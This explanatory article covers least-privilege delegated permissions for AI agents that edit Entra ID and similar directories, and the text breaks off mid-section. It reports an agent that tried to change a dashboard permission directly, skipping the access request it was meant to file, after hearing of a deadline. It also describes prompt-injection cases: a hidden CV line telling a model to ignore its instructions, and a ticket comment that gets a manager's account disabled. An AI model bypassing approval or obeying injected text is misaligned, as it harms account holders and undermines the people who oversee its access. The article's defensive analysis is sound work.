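# Least-privilege delegated permissions for AI agents that change identity and directory systems

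## Directories, agents and delegated permissions

A directory records an organisation's accounts, groups, roles, devices and applications, and which of them may use what. Microsoft Entra ID, Active Directory, Okta and Google Workspace all provide one. Administrators have long changed these records by hand or with scripts, and companies are now also connecting AI agents to them. An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions to reach a goal and carries them out with the tools attached to it. An agent that can change a directory can give or take away access to most of what a company runs on, so somebody has to decide which changes it may make and on whose behalf. One approach is to give the agent least-privilege delegated permissions, which means it acts for a signed-in person, can do nothing that person could not do, and holds only the permissions its task requires.

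### What a directory holds

A tenant is one organisation's own instance of a cloud directory. Microsoft's sample questions for an AI tool that queries Entra ID are a reasonable guide to what a tenant contains. Some are about people, such as which accounts are disabled or who has not signed in for 30 days. Others are about groups and their members, registered applications and their owners, licences bought and assigned, devices, and the holders of administrative roles. The directory also stores sign-in policies, such as a rule that administrators must confirm a sign-in with a second factor, and logs of who changed whose password.

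Other systems read these records instead of keeping their own. When an accountant opens the expenses application, for example, it sends her to the directory to sign in. The directory checks that her account is enabled and applies the policies that cover her, which may require a code from her phone. Her membership of the Finance group gives her access to the application, and a licence on her account gives her a mailbox. Some applications do keep their own user list, but a provisioning service fills it by copying accounts from the directory. None of these systems checks her employment contract, so an error in the directory's record makes her access wrong in several places at once.

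### Permissions, tokens and consent

A read returns what the directory holds without changing it, like looking up a colleague's extension number. A write creates, changes or deletes something in the directory, like entering a colleague's new surname after they marry. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial paper by the MIT engineers Saltzer and Schroeder, defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access and gave reading as opposed to writing as its example.

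For a long time, people delegated their permissions to a program by giving it their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this practice. The program had to store the password and gained far more access than it needed, and the owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. The OAuth standard replaced this practice. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print photographs she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in at a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. That server then issues the printing service an access token, so the service never sees her password.

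An access token is a string that represents specific permissions for a set period, much as a hotel key card opens certain doors until checkout. Each named permission in the token is called a scope. For the printing service, "view photographs" would be one scope and "delete photographs" another.

Programs read and change Entra ID mostly through Microsoft Graph, an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). Microsoft's overview of Graph permissions describes a naming pattern of resource, operation and constraint. `User.Read` lets a program read the profile of the signed-in user, while `Application.ReadWrite.All` lets it manage every application in the tenant. Small differences in these names can greatly change what a program is able to do, so `Write` and `All` are the first words to look for when approving a list of permissions.

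Consent is the approval of a permission, as when someone presses "Accept" to let a scheduling app see their calendar. Users can consent for their own data if the tenant's policies allow it, and administrators can consent for everyone in the tenant.

A directory role is a set of administrative rights that an organisation assigns to an account or a program. The head of a help desk, for instance, might hold the User Administrator role because her team opens accounts and resets passwords. The role stays with her account whichever program she uses, whereas a scope limits what one program may do with its token.

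The two kinds of permission that matter most for agents are delegated permissions and application permissions. In Microsoft's example, an application with the delegated permission `Files.Read.All` can read, on behalf of a user called Tom, only the files Tom could already open himself. A program holds an application permission in its own right, with no user signed in, as a nightly backup job might. If the backup job has `Files.Read.All` as an application permission, it can read any file in the organisation. Because the name is the same in both cases, a reviewer cannot tell from it alone how much the program can reach. Microsoft therefore allows only two senior roles, Privileged Role Administrator and Global Administrator, to consent to application permissions on Graph.

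A delegated permission is limited by both the agent's scopes and the signed-in user's own rights. If a receptionist signs in to an agent that holds a scope for changing all users, the agent still cannot disable the finance director's account for her, because she has no role that allows it. The agent's effective permission is what remains once scopes, roles, user rights and policies are combined. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, adds that in longer chains, where one agent hands work to another, each hand-over must narrow the set of permitted actions.

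### From a typed sentence to a directory request

A language model by itself produces text, so it lists the steps and the user carries them out one by one (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect models to outside systems. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an AI model through this protocol. The tools are often thin wrappers around an existing API, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. Each wrapper comes with a description of what it does and which inputs it takes, so that the model can select it and fill in the inputs.

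In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that the user works in. It runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers. The messages are short. One example in a July post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls a tool named "search" with a single argument, "otters". A directory tool receives requests about accounts in the same form.

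Microsoft describes how its MCP Server for Enterprise, the product behind the sample questions above, handles a request. An administrator asks how many users the tenant has. The model interprets this as a request for a count and calls a tool that searches a catalogue of example Graph requests for ones with a similar meaning. The results include one request for counting all users and another for counting guests. The model chooses the first, `GET /users/$count`, and passes it to a second tool to run. The server enforces both the administrator's own privileges and the client's scopes before forwarding the request to Graph. It returns Graph's structured reply to the model, which answers that the directory has 10,930 users.

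The permission check comes after the model has interpreted the question and selected a request. If the model had picked the count of guests by mistake, the check would have allowed that too, because the administrator may see both numbers. She could still catch the mistake, since the reply also shows the request that ran, according to Microsoft's set-up guide. South attributes the difficulty to the form of the instruction, because a click on a button records plainly what the user meant, whereas the agent has to interpret a typed sentence. Misreading a request for a count produces a wrong number, but misreading a write request changes a record.

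The specification published by the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them on its own. It recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but it does not require any particular way of arranging this, so whoever builds the application decides much of this.

Microsoft's server accepts only delegated permissions and cannot create, update or delete anything. For changes, Microsoft directs administrators to the Azure portal, PowerShell (its scripting tool) or Graph itself. *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs* (2026), an entry in a change log of Microsoft's documentation with summaries written by an AI model, still listed the server as a read-only preview on 12 August 2026. A company that wants an agent to change its Entra ID records therefore needs another route, such as an MCP server whose tools pass writes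 to Graph.

### Least privilege

The usual standard for how much such an agent should be allowed to do is least privilege, the sixth of eight design principles for protecting information in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that it limits the damage from an accident or an error. They also noted that if few programs hold a privilege, auditors have few to examine when someone misuses it. Levchenko's (2017) slides for a computer security course, *Principles*, reproduce the page, including a footnote that traces the principle to material published in *Communications of the ACM* a year before the paper.

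"The job" here means the task at hand. The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute, is more explicit. Its *Least Privilege* control allows only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks", and it covers processes acting on behalf of users, which fairly describes an agent with delegated permissions. Basing access on a job title would allow much more. An HR systems administrator may create accounts, reset passwords and assign licences at some point in the year, so her title can justify all of those rights, but recording that one person has moved from Sales to Finance requires changing only one attribute of one account.

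In its developer guidance, Microsoft considers an application overprivileged if it holds an unused or reducible permission. An application that only lists files but also has permission to read calendars holds an unused permission. One that only displays profiles but holds `User.ReadWrite.All` has a reducible permission, since `User.Read.All` would be enough. To check for either kind, a reviewer needs a list of the calls that the application makes when people use it as intended.

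Making that list takes deliberate effort, because excess permissions cause no trouble in daily work. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people soon complain when a protection mechanism wrongly refuses access, but may not notice in normal use when it wrongly allows access. An agent without the right to disable accounts will fail the first time it handles an employee's departure, but one with a needless right to delete groups may run for years without anyone noticing.

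South raises the objection that fixing permissions in advance suits agents in particular poorly, because their main appeal is flexibility. If nobody can predict what an agent will need tomorrow, nobody can work out the minimum permissions it should have. This is a serious problem for a general office assistant, but much less so for an agent that does the same few tasks every month.

### The staff-changes agent

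The staff-changes agent, a hypothetical example with invented figures, does this kind of repetitive work. A company with 5,000 accounts uses it to process 40 department moves and 25 departures a month. Together, the two tasks require four kinds of write operation.

| Task | Write | Times a month |
|---|---|---|
| Department move | Change the department attribute on the account | 40 |
| Departure | Disable the account | 25 |
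| Departure | End the account's sessions | 25 |
| Departure | Remove the account's group memberships | 25 × the number of groups per leaver |

Disabling the account blocks the next sign-in, but a program that already has an access token may be able to keep using it until it expires. Many programs also hold a refresh token, which Hardt describes as a credential for obtaining new access tokens when the old ones run out. Ending the sessions as well is meant to stop programs from getting new access tokens this way.

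The last row accounts for most of the writes. If the average leaver belongs to ten groups, the agent makes 250 removals a month, out of 340 writes in total. Those writes affect at most 65 of the 5,000 accounts, or 1.3 per cent. A scope that ends in `All` does not limit the agent to those accounts, so if the person it acts for can edit every account, the agent can too.

The agent also needs read access to match a name to the right account and to list the leaver's groups before removing the leaver from them. It does not need to create accounts, reset passwords, assign roles or add anyone to a group. The table counts only the writes that the agent itself sends. Changing a user's department can also have downstream effects, which are changes that other rules or systems make because of a write. The response to the write does not include these changes.

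An agent limited to these four writes can still make the wrong one. If a manager types "Priya is leaving Finance on Friday," Priya could be changing departments or leaving the organization, and the agent has permission to process either.

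## How an agent's permissions differ from a chatbot's

A chatbot, meaning a language model that replies in text and cannot itself change another system, could also misread the sentence about Priya. It might reply with the steps for closing Priya's account, but the HR administrator would have to carry them out herself, and she may well know, or check, that Priya starts in Sales on Monday. If the staff-changes agent misread the sentence, it would disable the account itself, and Priya would find out when she could not sign in.

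A chatbot and an agent can run on the same model, so the difference is what the company has connected to it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, grades systems by the actions they can take. The least flexible systems only answer. More flexible ones also retrieve information, and the most flexible can edit files, run commands or send requests that change something outside the model.

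### Four cases

Microsoft has products in the first two grades. One version of Copilot, its AI assistant, cannot draw on the organisation's files, emails or chats, according to Microsoft. Microsoft 365 Copilot can, but only if the user has permission to view them. Microsoft's read-only MCP server also retrieves data, but from the directory. A client needs the scope `MCP.User.Read.All` to count the tenant's users through it. The staff-changes agent belongs to the most flexible grade because it writes to the directory.

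| Case | Permissions held | Worst single error | Who sees the error before it takes effect | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without company data | None in the company's systems | Tells an administrator to run a harmful command | The administrator, before she runs it | Yes, by ignoring the answer |
| Chatbot that retrieves documents | The user's own read rights | Shows the user a salary file that a colleague shared too widely | Nobody | No, the user has read it |
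| Agent that only queries the directory | Read scopes, within the user's own rights | Omits an administrator from a list that an auditor relies on | The auditor, if she checks the request that ran | Yes, by running a correct query, unless someone has acted on the list |
| Agent that writes to the directory | Read and write scopes, within the user's own rights if delegated | Disables the wrong account or gives the wrong person access | Nobody, unless the company adds an approval step | Usually the change itself, but often not its consequences |

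A person has to act on a wrong answer from any of the first three systems before it changes the directory. If an administrator pastes a chatbot's script into PowerShell without reading it, the script runs with all her rights, and a mistake in it does as much damage as an agent's would. But she had the chance to read the script first, whereas with an agent somebody has to build in a chance for a person to review the change.

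A wrong write also changes the records that later permission checks use. Suppose an agent with broader rights than the staff-changes agent adds the wrong Priya to the payroll group. The next time she opens the payroll application, it checks her group membership and lets her in. No error message appears, because the check worked correctly on a false record. A mistaken query leaves everyone's access unchanged, so an agent's success at answering questions is weak evidence of how it will handle writes.

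Reading compares less favourably in the last column. An administrator can re-enable a disabled account in a minute, but cannot undo the disclosure of a colleague's salary to a user.

### The Drift thefts

The 2025 theft of data through Drift is a good test of the claim that writing is more dangerous than reading, because the thieves did most of their damage by reading. Drift is a chat product from Salesloft. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Drift to let website visitors contact it, and had connected Drift to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps customer records and support cases. Drift held its customers' OAuth tokens for such connections.

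Salesloft said in a statement, included in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that an intruder got into its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens from there. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, although most probably saw Drift as just another approved app.

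According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thieves used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce instances, then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

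According to Cloudflare's timeline of its own case (2025), the intruder logged in on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the intruder exported the support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare had not asked customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had. The company also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft had cut the Drift connections on 20 August, three days before Cloudflare learned that the intruder had used its connection.

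The case shows that read access alone can do harm. No person at Cloudflare saw the data before it left. Replacing a token makes the stolen copy useless, but a customer's stolen telephone number stays exposed. Read access can also lead to write access, because a key found in a support case may allow changes in another system.

The Drift breach is weaker evidence about chatbots' mistakes, because the chatbot made none. The thieves used the tokens directly, without going through the language model, so better answers from Drift would not have helped. The stolen access also went beyond reading, since the intruder deleted the export job to try to hide it. An agent with write access needs read access too, and somebody has to store its tokens, so it carries the same risk as Drift. It also adds the risk of wrong or malicious changes, and both risks are reasons to keep its permissions narrow.

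Narrow permissions did limit the damage in places. The thieves also held tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues state that the thieves could reach only accounts that had been specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same organisation. Okta also used Drift, and its regional security chief, Matt Immler, says in SC Media's *Okta’s new mission* (2025) that Okta knew where its token should be in use and blocked it elsewhere. Okta sells controls of this kind, so his account also promotes its products, but the control he describes is sensible.

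### A chatbot that could reset passwords

Product labels are a poor guide to permissions. Cloudflare calls Drift a chatbot and Immler calls it an AI agent, but the label made no difference to the access the tokens gave.

Meta's support assistant for Instagram is a clearer example because it looked like a chatbot but could trigger a change to an account. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes a tool that helps people who cannot get into their accounts. The tool could have a password-reset link sent to an email address on request. Because of a bug, the system did not check that the address belonged to the account, so strangers received reset links for other people's accounts. They could then log in if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication.

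The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected and says the breach began on 17 April, more than six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. In its letter, Meta calls its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners, and the total is probably an upper bound too.

Krebs on Security (2026) describes the takeovers as people tricking the assistant, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed there, compares such bots to human support staff whom a caller can persuade. But Meta maintains that the tool worked as intended and that a separate piece of code was at fault. If Meta is right, a model that was harder to trick would not have prevented the takeovers, because the missing check belonged in the separate code.

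Meta switched the tool off on the day it identified the problem, cancelled the outstanding links and made the affected users prove who they were. This gave the owners their accounts back and largely reversed the wrong write, but it could not undo the disclosure that the write had led to. Meta did not know what the intruders had read in the meantime, which could have included private messages.

A company that gives its help-desk chatbot a single password-reset tool should therefore assess it as an agent with write access. A reviewer will learn far more from the list of connected tools, and what each can change, than from the product's name.

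### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a version of this problem long before language models existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that turns source code into code a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system folder so that it could record usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

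Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify to the operating system which one to apply. Adding rules did not help much. The conditions for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors", and each change tended to open a new hole or break a legitimate program. His solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, and he did not have one.

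Delegated permissions prevent one form of this confusion in agents. If an agent ran on a shared administrator account, the receptionist could use it to disable the finance director's account. An agent with delegated permissions cannot do this for her. But this protection works only when the request comes from the person who has signed in. Agents read tickets, emails and documents as they work, and the directory cannot identify who wrote the text that led to a request.

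### Prompt injection

Prompt injection exploits this gap by placing instructions in text that a model will process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system, but the model may still follow his instruction.

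In SQL injection, the older attack in the title, an attacker types database commands into a website form. Developers can prevent this with queries that keep the typed text separate from the command, so the database never runs that text. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything before it, whoever wrote it. Marking outside text as data makes an attack harder, but David C thinks there is a good chance nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what an attack could achieve.

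Rights that are safe for a person can become unsafe for an agent. Suppose the staff-changes agent reads departure tickets with a free-text comment field, and a disgruntled leaver writes there that HR has also approved closing her manager's account. The HR administrator would find this odd and call someone, but the agent may treat it as part of the job. The signed-in administrator has the right to disable that account and the agent's scope covers the operation, so the directory accepts the request. The delegated permission has worked as designed, even though the leaver chose which account to disable.

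Goldin's comparison with support staff is fair, since people also fall for false instructions. But an administrator can notice that a request comes from someone who shouldn't be making it, whereas the model receives the ticket and its real instructions together as one piece of text.

The leaver also doesn't need to write anything that looks like a command. Kim and colleagues treat malicious data as a separate kind of attack from malicious instructions. A forged leaving date for the manager would have the same result, and a filter for suspicious instructions would not catch it.

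David C relays a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The leaver cannot disable anyone's account, so an agent that has read her comment should not be able to either. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the staff-changes agent from doing its job as soon as it read free text from an employee. The company could avoid this by giving the agent only an employee number, a type of change and a date, taken from fields that HR staff control. A field that offers "move" or "departure" would also have made clear what was meant about Priya. The language model would then have little to do, which is a fair argument for using an ordinary script for that part of the work.

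### The agent that skipped its access request

An agent can also attempt an unwanted write when nobody is attacking it. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, gives an example in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to a dashboard. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent tried to change the permission directly instead of filing a request.

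This is one anecdote, and Vuppala does not name the company or the model, or say how often the agent behaved properly in the same situation. Experiments on agents that pick stronger tools than they need are better evidence of how common overstepping is. The anecdote does show that an agent can overstep after only a remark about a deadline, without any malicious text. In the design Vuppala recommends, the agent's own connection can only check access, and a separate service holds the permission to change it. The application then refuses the agent's direct attempt to change access, whatever led to it.

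Telling the model in its prompt not to change permissions does not replace such a refusal. *Authorization and Identity Governance Inside AI Agents* (ashwinijwaghmare7, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security community blog, argues that a prompt cannot verify group membership or enforce a decision, and proposes a separate workflow that looks up the user's groups before anything happens. The principle is sound, but the sample workflow accepts the user's name as plain text from the agent. If the model fills in that name, an injected instruction could make it supply a manager's name instead, and the workflow would check the manager's groups and approve the request.

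## Choosing whose authority the agent uses

That workflow would be safer if it took the user's name from a signed access token. The directory issues the token after the user signs in, and the signature would no longer match if the model altered the name. This is a reason to let the agent act for a signed-in user, one of three arrangements Microsoft supports for agents in Entra ID. The other two are giving the agent its own application permissions and creating a user account for it.

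### Three sources of authority

Acting for a signed-in user suits work that a person starts and then checks. In an example from Microsoft, an agent schedules meetings for a user. The agent's limits follow the rights each user already has, so the organization using the agent does not have to write separate rules for each person.

Application permissions suit scheduled and background work, such as overnight monitoring. The work continues when an employee goes on holiday or resigns. The agent has the same access on every run, so a reviewer has to work it out only once. A delegated agent's access changes with whoever signs in. Microsoft's example is an agent that draws organisation charts and must read every profile in the tenant. Even so, Microsoft advises companies to use application permissions sparingly.

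A user account for the agent looks much like an employee's account. Microsoft intends it for agents that need a mailbox, access to team chats or a service that accepts only users. An organisation can give the account licences and add it to groups, but the account has no password, and only the agent identity linked to it can use it. The account starts with rights close to a guest's.

Many companies have made none of these choices deliberately. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys. If three agents share a key, nobody can tell from the directory which of them disabled an account.

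### What a delegated agent can change

For an agent that acts for a signed-in user, the rule is:

**effective permission = (scopes granted to the program ∩ rights of the signed-in user) − anything a policy blocks**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or whatever appears on both lists. Suppose the agent's scopes cover editing profiles and reading groups, and the HR administrator may edit profiles and reset passwords. The agent can edit profiles for her but cannot reset passwords. If a policy blocks access from laptops the company does not manage, and she signs in from her own, the agent can do nothing for her.

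Scopes belong to the program, so the same person can have different access through different programs. In a sample audit from Microsoft, the client for Claude has a single scope, for reading users through the read-only MCP server. A custom client has more than a dozen, including one for reading audit logs. An administrator with the right to see those logs could read them through the custom client but not through Claude. The command that grants these scopes has a risky default of granting every available scope if the administrator leaves out the list.

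The user's rights matter just as much. According to Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an administrator who grants a program `User.ReadWrite.All`, the scope for changing all users, is judging the application, not the user. So nobody has yet considered how much the program could do once a user with extensive rights signs in.

At the staff-changes company, the agent can have far more authority than the person it acts for. Suppose 50 of the company's 5,000 accounts belong to administrators, and the help desk may edit every account except those 50. An ordinary employee may edit only a few details of her own profile. The agent holds `User.ReadWrite.All` whichever of them it acts for.

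| Who is using the agent | Accounts it can change with the delegated permission | Accounts it can change with the application permission |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee | 1 | 5,000 |
| Help-desk administrator | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Global administrator | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The last column never changes because it doesn't depend on the user's rights. Microsoft says that a program with `User.ReadWrite.All` as an application permission can write attributes for all users, whoever is logged in to it. Microsoft also notes that a program can gain further rights from a directory role or from owning an object. A list of its application permissions may therefore not include all its rights.

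A delegated permission is therefore still broad when the user is an administrator. When a help-desk administrator uses the agent, it can change 99 per cent of the company's accounts, about 76 times as many as the 65 that need changing in a month. When a global administrator uses it, it can change the same number of accounts as it could with the application permission. The rows for administrators are the realistic ones, because ordinary employees have little reason to use an agent that processes departures, and it is in these rows that the user's own rights offer the least protection.

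Scopes can be just as ineffective at limiting an agent. Microsoft describes `Directory.AccessAsUser.All` as the most privileged delegated permission, with access to nearly every operation in Entra ID. An agent that holds it can do almost anything there that its user can. Microsoft blocks this scope and `User.ReadWrite.All` for its agent identities, but the block does not apply to agents that companies run as ordinary registered applications.

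The company can reduce the 4,950 by narrowing the scopes or by choosing a different person to sign in. If a global administrator sets up the agent and keeps using it under her own account because that setup already works, the agent has far more authority than it would under the HR administrator's account.

### Token exchange

To apply rules to a delegated agent, the directory must be able to identify both the user and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes two ways a program can act for a person. Under impersonation, any system that receives the program's token cannot tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token can name both parties.

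Their standard lets a program trade one token for another. For the staff-changes agent, an exchange with delegation would work like this:

1. The HR administrator signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies her.
2. The agent sends that token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`. It adds an `actor_token` that identifies the agent, and can name the service it wants to call and the scopes it needs.
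3. The server checks both tokens. The administrator's token may contain a `may_act` field naming who is allowed to act for her, in which case the server can compare it with the agent's identity.
4. The server issues a new token, which can have fewer scopes and a much shorter life than the original. In one of the standard's examples, it lasts 60 seconds.
5. The agent sends the new token with its request to the directory.

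A simplified version of the new token's contents would be:

```
{
  "sub": "hr.admin@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "staff-changes-agent" },
  "scope": "change-department disable-account"
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person whose rights apply, and `act` identifies the agent using them. With both fields, the company could let HR administrators disable accounts themselves but refuse the same request when it comes through an agent. The fields also help people find out later who made a change.

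The `actor_token` is optional, and without it the exchange can only produce impersonation. The agent still works, so nobody is likely to notice that its name is missing from the token. A reviewer can decode one of the agent's tokens and check for a field that identifies the agent.

Jones and colleagues also describe a token exchange as a one-time event, so cancelling the original token does not necessarily cancel the new one. If the company withdraws the HR administrator's access at noon, a token the agent obtained at 11:59 may still work, which is a good reason to make the new token expire quickly.

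The standard is less useful when agents pass work to one another. Suppose one agent reads departure tickets and hands them to the staff-changes agent. The token can list both agents by nesting one `act` field inside another, but a system that follows the standard must consider only the current agent when it decides on access. The ticket-reading agent is listed only for the record, so the directory could not use that agent's involvement as a reason to refuse a request. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles a single hand-over well but lacks support for longer chains.

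Suppliers also differ in how they record the two parties. Microsoft, for instance, has a field called `xms_sub_fct` for information about the subject. Existing standards do not define a consistent way to use `act` across different kinds of token, so *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes common rules. A company that connects agents from several suppliers should therefore test whether the receiving system reads these fields.

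### Microsoft's blueprints and agent identities

An agent identity is a directory account type that Microsoft created for AI agents, separate from users and ordinary applications. It was generally available by May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*. The agent identity holds the permissions but has no password, key or certificate. Those credentials belong to a blueprint, which is a template for creating one or more agent identities. The blueprint also obtains tokens for them.

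When the agent acts for a signed-in user, Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* sets out these steps:

1. The user signs in to the application she works in, which receives a token addressed to the blueprint.
2. The application passes this token to the blueprint.
3. The blueprint presents its own credential to Entra ID, names the agent identity it wants to use and receives an exchange token.
4. The agent identity sends both tokens to Entra ID and asks for access to a service such as Graph.
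5. Entra ID checks that the user's token is addressed to the blueprint, and that the exchange token comes from the blueprint and names this agent identity. It then issues a token for the service.

The request format differs from the one in Jones and colleagues' standard, but in both the server combines proof of the user with proof of the agent. The address check prevents the agent from taking a token that the user obtained for Graph and presenting it in step 4 as proof that she was using the agent.

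An agent working under application permissions has no user token. Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* also starts with the blueprint obtaining an exchange token, which the agent identity then uses to request access as itself.

The flow for an agent's user account is longer. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the agent identity uses the first exchange token to get a second that lets it act as the account. It then sends both tokens and the account's name to Entra ID, and receives a token for the service. Microsoft classifies this as a delegated token, although no person has signed in. The formula still applies, but its "user" is now an account whose rights the company chose for the agent.

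A reviewer can distinguish some of these cases by decoding the token. According to Semperis, a security company that tested the system, delegated scopes appear in a field called `scp` and application permissions in one called `roles`. An `scp` field does not prove that a person was involved, because an agent's user account also receives delegated tokens.

Keeping credentials on the blueprint leaves the company with fewer secrets to store and replace, but Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that a compromise of those credentials may affect every agent identity created from the blueprint. The damage would depend on the flow. To act for an employee, a thief would also need a token from that employee. For application permissions or an agent's user account, the flow requires only the blueprint's credential, so stealing it could be enough. Microsoft advises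 against using a client secret, which is in effect a password for a program, in production and prefers a managed identity, whose credentials the platform stores and replaces automatically.

Agent identities can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, so the division between credentials and permissions is not strict. According to Semperis, an administrator must mark a service's permissions as inheritable on the blueprint, and someone must consent to the permissions themselves. The permissions then pass to every agent identity made from the blueprint, including those created later. For delegated scopes, the administrator can choose up to 40 to pass on for each service, or pass on all the scopes the blueprint holds for it.

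This arrangement saves repeated approvals. Because an agent identity cannot show a user a consent screen, Microsoft also tells companies to approve the agent's delegated permissions on the blueprint in advance. But an approval meant for one agent can extend to others without anyone noticing. If the company made a reporting agent from the same blueprint as the staff-changes agent, the reporting agent could inherit the right to disable accounts. A separate blueprint for each agent that writes to the directory would avoid this and also limit the effect of a stolen credential.

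Semperis found that version 1.0 of Graph did not show inherited permissions in an agent identity's record, while the beta version did. An audit script that relied on version 1.0 would understate what some agents could do.

### Cross App Access

The staff-changes agent may also need data from outside the directory, such as a leaving date in a separate HR application. Employees usually sign in to both the agent and the HR application through the company's identity provider, such as Entra ID or Okta, which confirms who they are. In an ordinary OAuth connection, however, the agent's application gets its access token directly from the HR application. The identity provider therefore logs the administrator's sign-in but not the HR application giving the agent access to its data. Aaron Parecki, Okta's director of identity standards, calls this a "massive blind spot" in an interview with SC Media.

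Cross App Access sends the request through the identity provider instead. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, define the steps, which would look like this for the leaving date:

1. The HR administrator signs in, and the agent's application receives a signed statement of her identity.
2. The application sends the statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the HR application on her behalf.
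3. The identity provider checks the company's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a signed grant that names the administrator, the agent's application and the server that controls access to the HR application. The grant can also list scopes.
4. The agent's application presents the grant to that server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.
5. The agent uses the token to read the leaving date.

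The identity provider can now record which program asked for access to which application, and for whom, and it can refuse the request. The company can see and control these connections in one place instead of in each application separately.

The administrator does not see a consent screen for the HR application. SC Media says this helps least privilege, because repeated consent screens push companies to approve broad access once and leave it in place. An agent could instead request a short-lived, read-only token each time it needs one. However, the user also loses a chance to refuse. If the company's policy allows every agent to reach every application, the identity provider will approve and log the requests.

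The identity provider can log that the agent obtained a token, but it still cannot log which records the agent read, because the agent sends its later requests straight to the HR application. The application also sets how long the token lasts. Both the identity provider and the application have to support Cross App Access, and the provider cannot monitor connections that applications make directly with each other.

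SC Media counts 25 companies among the early adopters of Cross App Access, and the specification by Parecki and colleagues was still a draft in May 2026. The design gives identity providers a larger role, which benefits Okta because it sells them, but other suppliers can implement it too. Cross App Access adds little for changes to Entra ID itself, because Entra ID already issues the tokens that the agent uses.

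### Work with nobody signed in

Delegated access needs a user to sign in, so it does not suit work that has to run unattended. For example, a company may want each leaver's account disabled at six o'clock on their last day, when the HR administrator may already have gone home. Application permissions let the agent run without a signed-in user, but the user's own permissions then no longer limit what it can do. An agent that misread a name could disable any account its permissions covered, including one the HR administrator had no right to disable.

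A refresh token partly removes the need for a user to be present. Microsoft allows an agent identity to use one for background work, so the agent can continue under the HR administrator's authority after she closes the application. Her account's limits still apply, but she is no longer there to notice a mistake. A company that chooses delegated access so that a person will watch the agent loses that benefit when it allows refresh tokens.

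The agent's user account works unattended and still has a user's limits, but it is a poor choice for staff changes in Entra ID, such as disabling employees' accounts, because Microsoft doesn't let it hold privileged administrator roles. The restriction has had exceptions. Semperis managed to assign 3 of the 32 roles that Microsoft marks as privileged, though two of them were read-only. The account is a better fit for an agent that answers email from its own mailbox.

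The staff-changes agent handles 65 people a month, or about three per working day, so an HR administrator can sign in and stay with the agent while it works. Delegated access therefore adds very little work here. She should use an account with only the administrative rights that staff changes require, and a global administrator should not stand in for her when she is away. For departures that must take effect at a fixed hour, she could confirm the list during the day and have an ordinary script disable the accounts at that hour. The script would need an application permission, but it would follow a list she had checked and would not have to interpret any text.

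## Choosing the scopes and roles to grant

With the HR administrator signed in, the staff-changes agent is limited by the scopes its program holds and the roles she holds. Someone has to choose both, and a workable order is:

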